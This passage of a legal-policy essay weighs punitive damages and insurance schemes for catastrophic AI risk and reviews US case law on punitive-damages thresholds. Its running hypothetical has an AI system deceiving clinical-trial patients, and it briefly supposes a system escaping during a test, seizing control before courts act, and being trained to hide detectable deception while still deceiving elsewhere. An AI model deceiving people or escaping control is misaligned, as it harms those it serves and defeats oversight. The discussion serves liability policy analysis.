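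The award may also be too large to pay, which is the problem Weil set out to solve. Suppose the developer and its insurers could raise $200 billion. If the developer had a 1 in 10 chance of facing an $810 billion award, it would expect to pay $20 billion for an $81 billion risk. That is still a strong reason to be careful, but once the award exceeds what the developer and its insurers can raise, a further increase in the risk costs the developer nothing.

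Weil suggests that legislatures require developers to carry liability insurance that rises with the dangerous capabilities of their systems. But Cooter notes that many insurance contracts do not cover punitive damages and that some states forbid such coverage. Unless a legislature changed those rules, the developer would have to pay much of the award from its own assets. More frequent near misses would also make the damages easier to pay, since they would be spread over more, smaller awards.

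### Punishment without blame

Many lawyers would object to the calculation because they think punitive damages exist to punish. In *Retributive Damages*, Markel (2009) defines retributive punishment as condemnation that the state delivers by setting back an offender's interests, telling the offender and everyone else that the conduct is forbidden. A developer who took every reasonable precaution has done nothing that deserves condemnation. Markel contrasts retributive punishment with cost internalisation, the economists' aim of making people bear the full costs of what they do. Put crudely, he writes, cost internalisation means that you must pay for your mess but may go on making it.

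Under Markel's scheme, a court would fine the defendant a percentage of its wealth that rises with the reprehensibility of its conduct. The court could also take away any gains from the wrong and add legal fees and a modest fixed reward for the plaintiff. Most of the money would go to the state. A careful developer would owe no such fine, no matter how great a risk it had created.

Yet Markel would let courts award separate damages, alongside his retributive fines, for harms that would otherwise go uncompensated. He thinks "extra-compensatory" is often a better name for the whole category. Cooter likewise thinks that a court filling gaps in compensation should say so and avoid the language of punishment. The law professor Catherine Sharkey would use such damages to compensate society for costs that defendants impose on people outside the lawsuit, but she would still require recklessness.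 Markel considers that requirement inconsistent with the goal of making defendants bear the costs they cause.

A state could therefore reasonably answer the retributive objection by awarding the money Weil wants under another name and telling the jury that the award implies no wrongdoing. The change might also affect the standard of proof. Hawaii's court requires clear and convincing evidence partly because punitive damages stigmatise the defendant, and that reason is weaker if a blameless company might owe the money. Sharkey (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*, observes that state courts and legislatures retain some freedom to adopt economic deterrence as a goal, although the US Supreme Court has increasingly emphasised retribution.

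Renaming the damages would not make a $10 billion bill feel less like punishment to the company. The common law already makes someone who uses explosives pay for a cyclist's broken arm even if he was not at fault, but he owes damages only for that injury. Weil would make a developer that was not at fault pay for deaths it risked but did not cause. The best defence of this is that the developer would otherwise have put the public at risk without paying for it.

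The economic approach has an advantage when the defendant is a corporation. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a company's punitive damages often fall on its shareholders and customers without increasing the punishment of the employees at fault. This is a serious flaw if the aim is retribution, but much less of one if the aim is to make the price of an AI system reflect its dangers, because investors and customers also influence how many systems a company builds.

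Civil recourse theory raises a different difficulty. Its leading proponents, the legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, understand tort law as a way for people to hold to account those who have wronged them. The patients in the clinical trial can demand redress for the deception and for their illness. But the risk to a million strangers was not a wrong to the patients in particular, and it is hard to see why they should collect $10 billion for it. Weil would have legislatures send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, which reduces the windfall, but a civil recourse theorist could still ask why a private plaintiff should bring the public's claim. The practical answer is that the plaintiff has a reason to sue and evidence of what went wrong.

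Another objection is that pricing some risks at all is morally wrong. Cooter distinguishes acts that people may do if they pay for the harm from acts that the law forbids. He thinks prohibition often suits losses that money cannot make good, such as the death of a child. By that reasoning, a developer should not be able to buy the right to endanger a million people for $1 billion. Under Weil's proposal, a legislature could still ban the most dangerous systems and charge developers for the remaining risks. But Weil gives liability the larger role. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he disagrees with van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who think tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators act.

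### Jurors and numbers

Weil's formula requires jurors to estimate several probabilities and use them to set an award. Experiments give some reason to doubt that they would do so willingly. In *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade gave people personal injury cases that were identical except for the probability of detection. That probability made no difference to the punitive awards, although under the multiplier principle a lower probability should have led to a higher award. In a second study, substantial majorities rejected policies that would raise penalties when detection was unlikely and reduce them when it was likely.

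Discussion among jurors does not seem to make their awards more consistent. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) compared the individual judgments of over 3,000 citizens eligible for jury service with the verdicts they reached together in more than 500 mock juries. Deliberation made the dollar awards even more erratic. The awards were also systematically higher than the amount each jury's median member had first favoured. The researchers' explanation for the increase is that arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. When jurors instead rated how severe the punishment should be, deliberation raised the high ratings and lowered the low ones.

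Real verdicts can be just as inconsistent. In Alabama, one judge heard two identical cases against BMW. The first jury set punitive damages at $4 million, and the second refused to award any. Sunstein, Hastie and colleagues (2002) describe the pair in *Punitive Damages: How Juries Decide*, which draws on experiments with more than 600 mock juries and 8,000 citizens. Cooter reports that punitive awards in then-recent cases ranged from 0.1 to 410,000 times the compensatory award.

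Cooter's explanation is that people largely agree on which wrongs are worse but not on how many dollars each deserves. He therefore wants judges to give juries precise instructions for calculating an award, and Weil's formula could serve as one. If a jury found that the uninsurable harm was $1 billion and the chance of the near miss was 1 in 10, the award would be $10 billion, however angry the jurors were. People who would otherwise ignore the chance of detection might also take it into account if a judge told them to.

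The jury must still choose the formula's inputs. A jury that believed the expert who put the chance of extinction at one in a million would award 81 times as much as a jury that believed the expert who put it at zero. Hindsight could also distort the estimates. In the experiments that Sunstein, Hastie and colleagues describe, jurors often blamed defendants for omitting precautions that were not worth their cost. Jurors who have just heard how an AI system deceived its patients may find it hard to estimate the risk as it appeared before release. A legislature could reduce this danger by having an expert body estimate the uninsurable risk and leaving the jury to decide what happened to the plaintiff.

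The evidence that punitive damages deter anyone is also weak. In *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, Viscusi (1998) compared states that allow them with states that do not, using accident rates, chemical spills, medical malpractice injuries and other measures. He found no significant deterrent effect and concluded that punitive damages impose economic penalties more or less at random. His findings are a good reason not to assume that larger awards will make companies safer, but they are less decisive against Weil, because companies can plan only for charges they can predict, and the awards Viscusi studied were hard to predict. A company that sells one product nationwide may also design it for the strictest states, which would shrink the differences between states even if punitive damages do deter.

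### Rare near misses and hidden ones

Some catastrophes might happen without a smaller accident first. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a reader worried that an AI system might take control before any court could respond. Weil conceded that his framework would not work very well if the people running AI companies expected near misses to be rare.

In the illustration, the incentive disappears quickly as the near miss becomes less likely. If the near miss had a 1 in 10,000 chance, the formula would require an award of $10 trillion. A developer that could raise $200 billion would then expect to pay $20 million for a $1 billion risk, or 2 percent of its cost. If the catastrophe would come without a near miss, the developer would expect to pay nothing.

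Weil proposes compulsory insurance as a partial remedy. Before training or releasing a system, the developer would have to persuade a more cautious insurer to cover it. This would help if the developer wrongly believed that near misses were unlikely, since the insurer might know better, but much less if the developer was right. An insurer that expects few claims will charge a low premium, and it has no more reason than the developer to fear a judgment that no court will ever issue.

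A developer might also respond to the threat of punitive damages by eliminating near misses without making catastrophe any less likely. For example, it could train the clinical trial system never to deceive patients without reducing its tendency to deceive people elsewhere. The public would then lose the warning that near misses provide. Weil calls this a potential Goodhart problem, after the observation that a measure stops being useful once people start aiming at it.

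In theory, his formula removes most of the benefit of doing this. If the developer halved the chance of the near miss to 1 in 20 but did nothing about the catastrophic risk, the award would double to $20 billion, so the expected punitive damages would still be $1 billion. But this works only if the jury knows the new probability and the developer can pay the larger award. A developer with $15 billion would cut its expected punitive damages to $750 million, and one that prevented every near miss would pay none.

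Weil therefore says the formula must put heavy weight on elasticity. Suppose a system could cause two kinds of accident, each with a 1 in 10 chance and $50 million of injuries. Precautions have an elasticity of 1 for deception and 0.2 for faulty medical advice. With the same $1 billion of uninsurable harm, the victims of deception would receive about $8.3 billion in punitive damages and the victims of bad advice about $1.7 billion. If the developer can reduce the damages it owes by preventing accidents, it would gain more from preventing deception, which also does more to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

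This protection is limited because the formula compares each injury only with the average. If precautions against every kind of near miss did almost nothing about the catastrophic risk, all the elasticities would be low, but the ratio of an injury's elasticity to the average could still be 1. The developer would then owe the full amount and learn little about how to reduce the risk. In his comments, Weil says that punitive damages should be available only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. A court would have to add that condition to the formula.

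A company can also hide a near miss, for instance by settling quickly on condition that the victim keeps silent. The multiplier principle would justify higher awards for the near misses that come to light. But higher awards also give companies more reason to hide them, so a state that adopted Weil's proposal would probably also need to require companies to report incidents.

### A government fee instead

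Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, accepts that ordinary liability cannot deter uninsurable risks but thinks Weil has chosen the wrong remedy. He argues that Weil's use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate due process. He also doubts that courts could easily find injuries that correlate with uninsurable risks, and he expects their estimates to be improvised and to vary widely. As a result, he thinks developers would get only a weak and confusing signal about what to fix, and might decide that a strong legal team was a safer investment than safety research.

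Trout proposes that the government act as the insurer and charge for the risk before training starts. Any developer whose planned system exceeded a threshold of computing power would have to join the programme and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate in regular surveys how likely they were.

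To encourage honest answers, the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say, and the government pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. An expert who believes that most of the others are honest does best by being honest too. Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee and making sure that most respondents are independent.

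In the illustration, a fee based on the same estimates would be $1 billion, payable in advance. The government would not have to wait for a near miss or divide by its probability, and a developer could not lower the fee by hiding accidents. If the estimate included a one in a million chance of extinction, the fee would be $81 billion, and a developer that could not pay it would not be allowed to train the system. Under Weil's proposal, the same developer could train the system and would face bankruptcy only after a near miss.

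The fee would still depend on experts' guesses about extinction. But all developers would face the same published estimate, and their bills would not depend on which jury they drew. Trout acknowledges that his survey method needs more testing and that no government could pay out after an existential catastrophe. For the worst risks, his insurance is therefore effectively a tax.

Pricing the fee well would not be easy either. Trout criticises the indemnity fees that the US government charged nuclear plants because they depended on each plant's maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to run a plant more safely once they had chosen its size. His own fee would rise with computing power, so it would have the same weakness unless the survey also distinguished careful developers from careless ones.

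Trout has since put more emphasis on private insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) recommends that the law require cover for catastrophic accidents and encourage the few leading developers to form a specialised insurer, preferably jointly owned. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research. A joint insurer could inspect its members and charge the careless ones more, but it would have little reason to charge for the risk of disasters that cost far more than it could pay. Weil's punitive damages could give it a reason if the state let it cover them, because it would then pay part of the expected cost of a catastrophe after every near miss.

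## Where has American law allowed punitive damages for less than recklessness?

Trout calls Weil's use of punitive damages unprecedented. Making a developer pay punitive damages for a catastrophe that never happened does seem unprecedented, but a few American statutes already allow punitive damages without proof of recklessness. The clearest example is Alabama's wrongful death statute. If a defendant's negligence causes a death, the jury can award punitive damages and no other kind.

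### How Alabama came to punish negligence

Under the old common law, a careless driver owed a man damages for breaking his leg but owed his family nothing for killing him. State legislatures began to change this in the mid-nineteenth century by creating wrongful death claims. The legislatures limited the damages to financial losses, according to *Children, Wrongful Death, and Punitive Damages* (Lens, 2020). Parents who lost a child could recover what the child would have contributed to the household before adulthood, minus the cost of raising the child. Most states now also allow damages for the loss of the relationship, though many cap them.

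Alabama's wrongful death statute lets the representative of the dead person's estate recover "such damages as the jury may assess" for a death caused by a wrongful act, omission or negligence. FindLaw's *Section 6-5-410 Wrongful Act, Omission, or Negligence Causing Death* traces the statute to the state's Code of 1852, and *James v. Richmond & Danville Railroad* dates the general right to sue to an act approved on 5 February 1872.

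Those words do not mention punishment. Alabama's judges added it in decisions going back to 1877. They reasoned that the legislature wanted to prevent deaths rather than compensate for them, so the damages must be punitive. The original title, "An Act to Prevent Homicides", supports that reading. Lawyers still call the statute the Homicide Act, although it covers accidents and leads only to civil suits. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania cited some of these Alabama decisions when it had to apply the state's law.

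Merrell, a party in a 1980 Alabama Supreme Court case, argued that the judges had misread the statute, because the common law did not punish negligence and the legislature had moved the statute to the civil part of the code in 1886. Merrell wanted families to recover compensatory damages, and punitive damages only for conduct worse than negligence, such as malice. That would have brought Alabama close to the usual American rule, but the old interpretation survived.

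### The elevator in the department store

The US Supreme Court considered the statute after a death at the Louis Pizitz department store in Birmingham. According to Bhamwiki's local history page *Pizitz v. Yeldell*, the operator of a customer elevator failed to close the inside door. The elevator started suddenly and caught Carrie Yeldell between the cab and the shaft, killing her. A jury awarded her estate $9,500.

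The store accepted that it was liable for its employee's negligence but objected to being punished for it. Under the rule the California court applied to Ford, an employer owes punitive damages only if it or its managers share the blame. Federal judges had taken a similar view in *Lake Shore Railway v. Prentice*. A federal appeals court followed that case in *Sloss-Sheffield Steel & Iron Co. v. Drane* and refused punitive damages against a company that had neither authorised nor ratified its employee's conduct. The store argued that Alabama's statute was so oppressive and arbitrary that it violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to take property without due process of law.

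Alabama's own courts disagreed. In *Louis Pizitz Dry Goods Co. v. Yeldell*, Anderson (1925) answered a long attack on the statute by noting that the damages, though punitive, had to rest on an actionable wrong. The US Supreme Court affirmed in 1927. Justice Stone accepted that the store was "personally without fault" and that Alabama allowed punitive damages for conduct with "no element of recklessness, malice, or willfulness", but he did not think either point made the statute unconstitutional. He reasoned that workers' compensation laws already made blameless employers pay for accidents, and that the common law had long made employers liable for their employees' torts. In *Prentice*, the Court had chosen between two common law rules and had not decided a constitutional question.

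A legislature could therefore try "to preserve human life by making homicide expensive", as Stone put it. It could charge people who were not directly to blame but could guard against the danger through how they ran their affairs. A store, for example, can train its elevator operators or buy an elevator that will not move with the door open. This reasoning is close to the economists' case for making companies bear the cost of the risks they create.

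Two features of the case limit its value to Weil. First, the operator was negligent, so the Court did not consider punitive damages for an accident that happened despite everyone's reasonable care. Second, the $9,500 was all the estate could recover under the statute, so the Court did not have to decide whether a state could add a large punitive award for negligence to full compensation. In another state the jury might have awarded a similar sum as compensation, and Stone called the distinction between punitive and compensatory damages "a modern refinement". It is also uncertain how much of his opinion survives the Court's later limits on punitive damages.

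### What Alabama juries hear

In *Benjamin C. Deese v. Jerald Brown*, Justice Bryan (2024) quoted a recent jury instruction. The judge told the jurors that the damages were meant to preserve human life, punish the defendant and deter him and others. The amount had to be "directly related" to his culpability. The jurors were not to consider the monetary value of the lives lost, because the damages were not meant to compensate the family.

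Lawyers who are used to other states' rules sometimes argue about recklessness anyway. In *Griffin v. Modular Transportation Company* (2014), the defendants asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama to throw out a claim of wantonness, roughly Alabama's word for recklessness. The judge told both sides that they were wasting their time and his, because the estate had the same right to punitive damages whether the driver's conduct was negligent, reckless or wanton.

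In *Daniels v. East Alabama Paving, Inc.* (Alabama Supreme Court, 1999), the estate of a girl killed in an accident on Interstate 85 blamed a hazard that a paving company had created. The trial judge ruled for the company on wantonness without sending the question to the jury. That ruling would have barred punitive damages in most states, but the jury here awarded $5 million.

The estate also receives little if the jury sees little in the negligence to punish. In the Deese case, Raymond Trigger turned from his roadside mailbox towards his driveway and crossed into the path of Benjamin Deese's truck. Trigger's wife Florence died at the scene, and Raymond died about two months later. The jury awarded $50,000 for her death and nothing for his, then raised the award for his death to $1 after the judge explained that the law did not allow zero.

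The trial judge ordered a new trial, and the Alabama Supreme Court reversed the order. In Alabama, a judge may reduce an excessive award for wrongful death but may not order a new trial only because the award is too small. The rule is more than a century old, and the court first applied it to an award of one cent. Bryan saw no reason to change it. He also quoted an 1892 decision under which negligence can be so slight that it deserves only nominal damages. Alabama therefore allows punitive damages for wrongful death without recklessness, but the amount still depends on how blameworthy the defendant was.

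### From one dollar to $10 million

Awards vary widely. The highest in the table comes from *Springhill v. West* (2023), in which the Alabama Supreme Court also compared most of the earlier awards.

| Year of decision | Cause of death | Amount upheld |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | Department store elevator | $9,500 |
| 1992 | Car accident, claim against General Motors | $7.5 million, after a reduction |
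| 2003 | Tractor-trailer accident, claim against Mack Trucks | $6 million, after a reduction |
| 2012 | Medical malpractice | $4 million, reduced from $20 million |
| 2021 | Medical malpractice | $6.5 million |
| 2023 | Opioid overdose in a hospital | $10 million, reduced from $35 million |
| 2024 | Collision with a truck | $50,000 and $1 |

The table leaves out verdicts that courts later threw out. In one such case, Alabama's high court threw out $20 million in punitive damages against a rehabilitation hospital because the trial judge had given the jury misleading instructions, as Kang (2018) reported in *Ala. High Court Wipes Out $20M Award In Patient Death Suit*.

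The larger awards are weak evidence of what juries award for ordinary carelessness. In the 2023 case, a nurse at Springhill Memorial Hospital gave John West 8 milligrams of Dilaudid, a powerful opioid, in under two hours, when a proper starting dose was at most 1 milligram. The hospital admitted that it had known for years that opioids could stop patients breathing, yet it had no policies on giving them intravenously. After West died, the nurse denied under oath that she had given him any Dilaudid, and the hospital did not order the kind of autopsy that its own rules required. A jury in another state might well have found this reckless. Alabama juries need not classify the conduct, so most verdicts don't show what the jury would have awarded for negligence alone. The paving case is better evidence because the judge had ruled out wantonness.

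The hospital complained that it had no fair warning of a $10 million award. When West died in 2014, the largest award the court had upheld for a malpractice death since 1996 was $4 million. The majority replied that malpractice cases were not the only fair comparison and that older awards had to be adjusted for inflation. An economist testified that the $7.5 million award in the General Motors case was worth about $15.4 million in early 2022.

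Three of the nine justices would have reduced the award. Justice Cook calculated that the highest malpractice award upheld since 1996 had risen by 150 percent in less than two years, or 92 percent after inflation. He noted that in most cases a court can check a punitive award against the compensatory one. In an Alabama death case there is no compensatory award, and the statute gives jurors no numbers to start from. Even Justice Shaw, who voted to uphold the $10 million award, wrote that there was "no precise formula" for deciding when an award is too high.

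If a legislature drops the recklessness requirement and leaves the amount of punitive damages to the jury, companies will struggle to predict what an accident will cost them.

### Paying for punishment but not for loss

Some Alabama judges have criticized the state's rule. In *Alabama Power Co. v. Turner*, Justice Houston (1991) argued that people have a constitutional right to life and to a remedy for its wrongful loss. He thought the courts, himself included, had overlooked this because they were used to the statute. A judge writing separately in *Kumar v. Lewis* called the method of assessing damages "our peculiar system". No other state limits wrongful-death damages to punitive damages.

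The most obvious complaint about a punitive-only rule is that the family's loss does not count toward the award. The Triggers' estates wanted money for the relatives' suffering and the cost of the suit, and the court held that neither was a reason to increase the award. The rule also works badly when defendants are immune from punitive damages. LegiScan's *AL SB320* (2014) describes a bill that would have made federal agencies and other immune bodies pay compensatory damages for deaths, but the bill died in committee.

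Defenders of Alabama's wrongful death law argue that life is priceless. Hare Wynn's *Why Alabama's Wrongful Death Law Uses Punitive-Only Damages* makes this case, although Hare Wynn is a law firm that represents bereaved families and benefits from large awards. Alabama's legislature seems to have accepted some version of the argument. It caps most punitive awards at three times the compensatory damages or a fixed sum, whichever is greater, but exempts wrongful death. The fixed sum, which rises with inflation, started at $500,000 for most claims and $1.5 million for physical injuries. In 1995, the state's supreme court struck down as unconstitutional an earlier $1 million cap on wrongful death awards against health care providers.

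A better argument for Alabama's rule than the pricelessness of life is that damages do not depend on what the victim earned. When damages depend on lost earnings, killing a child or a pensioner costs a company less, so a company that looks only at its legal bills has less reason to protect them. But a state can fix that problem by allowing generous compensation for the loss of a relative, without abolishing compensation and making all damages punitive.

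The legislature's treatment of employers is a more useful model. According to the Alabama code headings on Justia, one section limits an employer's liability for punitive damages based on an employee's conduct, and another leaves wrongful death actions unaffected. A state can therefore keep its ordinary rules for most torts and write a stricter one for a harm it particularly wants to prevent.

### Gross negligence in Massachusetts and Texas

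Some states set the threshold for punitive damages between ordinary negligence and recklessness. In Massachusetts, chapter 229, section 2 of the General Laws lets a family recover compensatory damages for a wrongful death, plus punitive damages of at least $5,000 if the defendant's conduct was malicious, wilful, wanton, reckless or grossly negligent. Since the statute lists recklessness separately, gross negligence must cover less culpable conduct.

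The contractor who never checked whether the road had reopened might be grossly negligent without being reckless. If his flying stone had killed the cyclist, a Massachusetts jury could still award punitive damages under the state's wrongful death statute, which would not apply if the stone had only broken her arm.

The same contractor would probably escape punitive damages in Texas, even though Texas law also uses the term "gross negligence". Chapter 41 of the state's Civil Practice and Remedies Code requires an extreme degree of risk, and the defendant must have had "actual, subjective awareness" of that risk and gone ahead with conscious indifference to other people's safety. This is stricter than the Third Restatement's definition of recklessness, which a defendant can meet without realising the danger. Kentucky's legislature enacted a similar awareness requirement, but the state's highest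 court struck it down in *Williams v. Wilson*.

A state that wanted to reach more AI developers by adopting a gross negligence standard would therefore have to define the term. The Massachusetts definition could cover a company that released a powerful system without testing it and so never learned what it could do. Under a definition that requires knowledge of the risk, that company might avoid punitive damages. Neither definition would cover a developer that took every reasonable precaution.

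### Triple damages

Under section 4 of the federal Clayton Act, anyone whose business or property is harmed by an antitrust violation can recover three times the loss, plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable lawyer's fee. The jury does not have to judge how blameworthy the defendant was. If cement makers secretly agree on prices and overcharge a builder by $1 million, the builder recovers $3 million without having to prove malice.

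Like punitive damages, the extra $2 million deters price-fixing and gives the builder a reason to sue. Polinsky and Shavell's formula would give the same amount if price-fixers had a one in three chance of having to pay. But the multiplier is the same in every case, so a cartel that was almost certain to escape detection pays no more for the same harm than one that was easy to detect. The advantage of a fixed multiplier is that companies know it in advance, which they do not in an Alabama death case.

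Antitrust is a weaker precedent for accidents than it first appears, because price-fixers intend to agree on prices even if they don't intend to harm a particular builder. A developer whose system escapes during a test did not choose to cause the escape.

Tripling would also do little about uninsurable risk. In the earlier clinical trial example, triple damages would add $100 million to the $50 million in compensation. Since the near miss had only a 1 in 10 chance, the developer would have expected to pay an extra $10 million for a $1 billion risk.

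Antitrust law's remedy for harm that has not yet happened is an injunction, a court order to stop. In 1927 the U.S. Supreme Court heard a case about a union whose members refused to work on stone that non-union labour had partly cut. The record did not show whether the stone companies had lost any money, but the Court held that a "dangerous probability" of injury was enough for an injunction. To collect triple damages under section 4, the companies would have had to prove an injury.

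### A death in the clinical trial

Alabama's statute comes closest to what Weil wants. If one of the patients the AI system deceived had died, and the developer had been negligent but not reckless, an Alabama jury could have awarded punitive damages. The patient's lawyer could have argued that risking a million lives made the developer's conduct worse, and under the instruction in the Deese case, jurors consider how bad the conduct was.

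The argument might fail on appeal. When Alabama courts review the size of a punitive award, they compare it with the harm that occurred or was likely to occur, and a disaster with a one in 10,000 chance of happening is not likely in any ordinary sense. The jury would also have to match the amount to how much the developer was to blame, so a small lapse could justify a small award even if the uninsurable risk was $1 billion. If the developer had taken reasonable care, the estate would normally recover nothing under the statute.

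If the patients had fallen ill and recovered, the Homicide Act would not apply. Alabama's cap for physical injuries would usually limit any punitive damages a patient won to the greater of three times compensatory damages or $1.5 million, adjusted for inflation. Under Weil's formula, punitive damages would be 200 times compensatory damages.

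## Could a state court lower the threshold on its own?

In a state where judges created the recklessness requirement, the highest court could drop it without the legislature. California's highest court could not, because the state's Civil Code sets the grounds for punitive damages. Alabama's judges allowed punitive damages for negligence, but they were interpreting a statute. Weil told Filan that courts have the power to lower the threshold and should use it, but that he does not expect them to. Courts have changed the threshold before, though they have raised it more often than they have lowered it.

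### Getting the question to the highest court

A court can change the common law only while deciding a real dispute, and normally only if a party has asked it to. In the early 1980s, Maine's highest court hinted in several opinions that it was ready to reconsider punitive damages, but the defendants in those cases had not properly raised the point. The court could take up the question in *Tuttle v. Raymond* because the defendant, Ralph Raymond, had argued from the outset that Maine should not recognise punitive damages at all. Raymond had sped through a red light and hit another car, shearing it in half and seriously injuring a passenger, Hattie Tuttle. A jury awarded her $50,000 in compensatory damages and $22,000 in punitive damages. Justice Violette (1985) wrote the court's unanimous opinion.

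Suppose a patient from the clinical trial sues the AI developer and asks for punitive damages while conceding that the developer was not reckless. The trial judge and any intermediate appeals court must reject that part of her claim, however persuasive they find Weil's argument, because they have to follow the highest court's precedents. Only the highest court can overrule its own decisions, and in many states it can decline to hear the appeal. The developer can also end the case at any point by settling, and if it feared a new rule, it would have good reason to offer her a generous sum.

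Some cases bring the question to a state's highest court faster. In Wisconsin, Ford asked the trial judge to dismiss a punitive damages claim, and the state's highest court ruled on the question before any trial. Maryland's highest court once answered a question from a federal judge in Virginia, under a statute that lets federal courts ask it about unsettled Maryland law. In a later case, the Maryland court ordered the parties to address what the threshold for punitive damages should be.

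### Maryland lowers the threshold and raises it again

The question from Virginia concerned a fatal collision in Maryland in 1970. According to a Baltimore law review note, *Torts-Punitive Damages-Allowed in Maryland for Wanton Disregard of Human Life*, a concrete pipe company had entrusted a truck to an 18-year-old labourer who had no chauffeur's licence and no experience with that type of truck. His only previous driving had led to three traffic violations. The truck, which was unsafe, hit a car and killed a boy. The boy's family wanted punitive damages, but a 1944 decision seemed to require proof of fraud, malice or evil intent.

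Judge Levine, writing for the court in *Smith v. Gray Concrete Pipe Co.* (1972), found that more and more states allowed punitive damages for aggravated misconduct on the roads, and the court joined them. It took its new standard, "a wanton or reckless disregard for human life", from the state's crime of manslaughter by automobile, as the court recalled in *Nast v. Lockett* (1988). Levine warned that a flexible test could become "virtually unlimited in its application", and the court limited the change to motor vehicles.

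Lower courts soon applied the standard to other accidents anyway, including injuries from defective products. In 1992, in the asbestos case *Owens-Illinois, Inc. v. Zenobia*, Maryland's highest court overruled its 1972 decision. It found that juries had reached inconsistent verdicts on similar facts and that companies could not tell which conduct would expose them to punishment. To win punitive damages, a plaintiff injured by negligence now had to prove evil motive, intent to injure, ill will or fraud. In a product case, she had to prove that the maker knew of the defect and deliberately disregarded the danger. A maker that deliberately avoided learning of the defect counted as knowing about it, but negligence was not enough, "no matter how gross, wanton, or outrageous".

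Judge Bell, who dissented in part in *Zenobia*, thought the change was significant and perhaps revolutionary. A year later, in *Komornik v. Sparks*, Judge Rodowsky (1993) agreed with a trial judge that a plaintiff could not recover punitive damages from a drunk driver who had caused a four-vehicle accident, because she had not shown actual malice. *Are Punitive Damages Available to Plaintiffs Involved in Motor Vehicle Accidents*, a summary of Maryland law by the law firm Semmes, still lists actual malice as the test.

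### Maine and Wisconsin

Before the Tuttle case, Maine's courts had said that "wanton, malicious, reckless or grossly negligent" conduct was enough for punitive damages. Violette thought this far too broad. He kept punitive damages but required the plaintiff to prove malice, by showing either that the defendant bore her ill will or that his deliberate conduct was so outrageous that a jury could infer malice. Recklessness alone was no longer enough, so Raymond, who had plainly driven recklessly, owed Tuttle only compensatory damages.

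Wisconsin's court reached the opposite conclusion on a related question. In 1975, a car hit a 1967 Ford Mustang from behind and pushed it into oncoming traffic. The fuel tank ruptured, and two of the four people inside died. The survivors and the families alleged that Ford had known the tank was dangerous and had chosen not to recall the cars, to save money and avoid bad publicity. Ford argued that punitive damages were available only for intentional wrongdoing. Justice Abrahamson (1980), in *Wangen v. Ford Motor Co.*, disagreed and held that plaintiffs could recover punitive damages in a negligence or strict liability case if they also proved "outrageous" conduct, which included reckless disregard of other people's rights.

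Weil's supporters can find much to like in Abrahamson's opinion. Ford had argued that compensatory damages already gave it enough reason to make safe cars. Abrahamson replied that some companies might find it cheaper to pay damages than to change their practices, and she cited a 1908 case about a blaster who had damaged a neighbour's buildings for that reason. But she treated this as a reason to punish outrageous companies, not careful ones, and wrote that punitive damages "do not rise from negligence". Wisconsin's highest court still required outrageous conduct in *Steven Joel Sharp v. Case Corporation*, a product liability case about a 1992 accident.

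The table lists these decisions along with Hawaii's recent one.

| Decision | What the court did | Lowest conduct that sufficed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland, 1972 | Lowered the threshold for motor vehicle cases | Wanton or reckless disregard for human life |
| Wisconsin, 1980 | Allowed punitive damages in product cases | Reckless disregard of others' rights |
| Maine, 1985 | Raised the threshold | Outrageous deliberate conduct from which a jury can infer malice |
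| Maryland, 1992 | Raised the threshold | Evil motive, intent to injure, ill will or fraud; in product cases, deliberate disregard of a known defect |
| Hawaii, 2025 | Replaced its old terms with the Third Restatement's | Recklessness, or otherwise outrageous conduct |

Five decisions are too few to establish a trend, but none of these courts allowed punitive damages for ordinary negligence, let alone for an accident that happened despite reasonable care. Even when Maryland lowered its threshold, it went no further than recklessness. Maryland's court was also reacting in 1992 to a growing number of punitive claims and some very large awards. A plaintiff asking for $10 billion from a developer that had done nothing reckless would raise the same concern.

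### Reasons for overruling a precedent

Judges follow precedent to keep the law predictable and treat similar cases alike. They depart from it when they think the earlier decision was wrong, when the rule no longer serves its purpose, when it has proved unworkable or when conditions have changed. They also consider who has relied on the old rule.

Maryland's court said its 1972 decision was a mistake because it conflicted with older cases, including one from 1884. A plaintiff trying to remove the recklessness requirement would find little such support in older cases. Wisconsin adopted punitive damages in 1854 and Maine in 1861, and courts in both states have tied these damages to aggravated conduct ever since.

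She would do better to ask whether the requirement serves its purpose. Violette described deterrence as the proper justification for punitive damages, and he accepted that an old doctrine may survive by serving a new purpose. Weil's argument fits that reasoning, since compensatory damages fail to deter uninsurable risks whether or not the developer is reckless. But Violette also used deterrence to defend a higher threshold, because he thought awards for less culpable conduct would weaken the deterrence of truly bad conduct. Maryland's court also treats punishment as a purpose equal to deterrence, and a careful developer does not deserve punishment.

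On workability, the change would spare juries the vague question of whether a developer was reckless but raise several new ones, such as how likely a catastrophe that never happened had been. Maryland's judges wanted companies to be able to predict what would expose them to punitive damages. Under Weil's proposal, a developer could easily predict that any near miss would expose it to them, but it could not easily predict the amount. A formula would make the amount more predictable, but Violette thought the absence of a precise formula was one of the strengths of punitive damages, because a jury could fit the award to the defendant, and a company that knew the maximum it would have to pay might decide that the wrong was worth committing.

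The plaintiff's best argument is probably that conditions have changed. Abrahamson quoted an old principle that the common law adapts to "varying conditions". Weil told Filan that courts have not seriously reconsidered the recklessness requirement in a long time and that AI should give them a reason to. He suggested that the requirement may have done little harm before because other policies dealt with most of the problems that larger awards would have addressed. But the plaintiff would have to persuade the court that a catastrophe is a real possibility, and specialists disagree about that. A doubtful judge might leave the matter to the legislature. In 1877, Wisconsin's Chief Justice Ryan wrote that he had always regretted his court's decision to allow punitive damages, but that after 23 years it was too late for judges to undo it.

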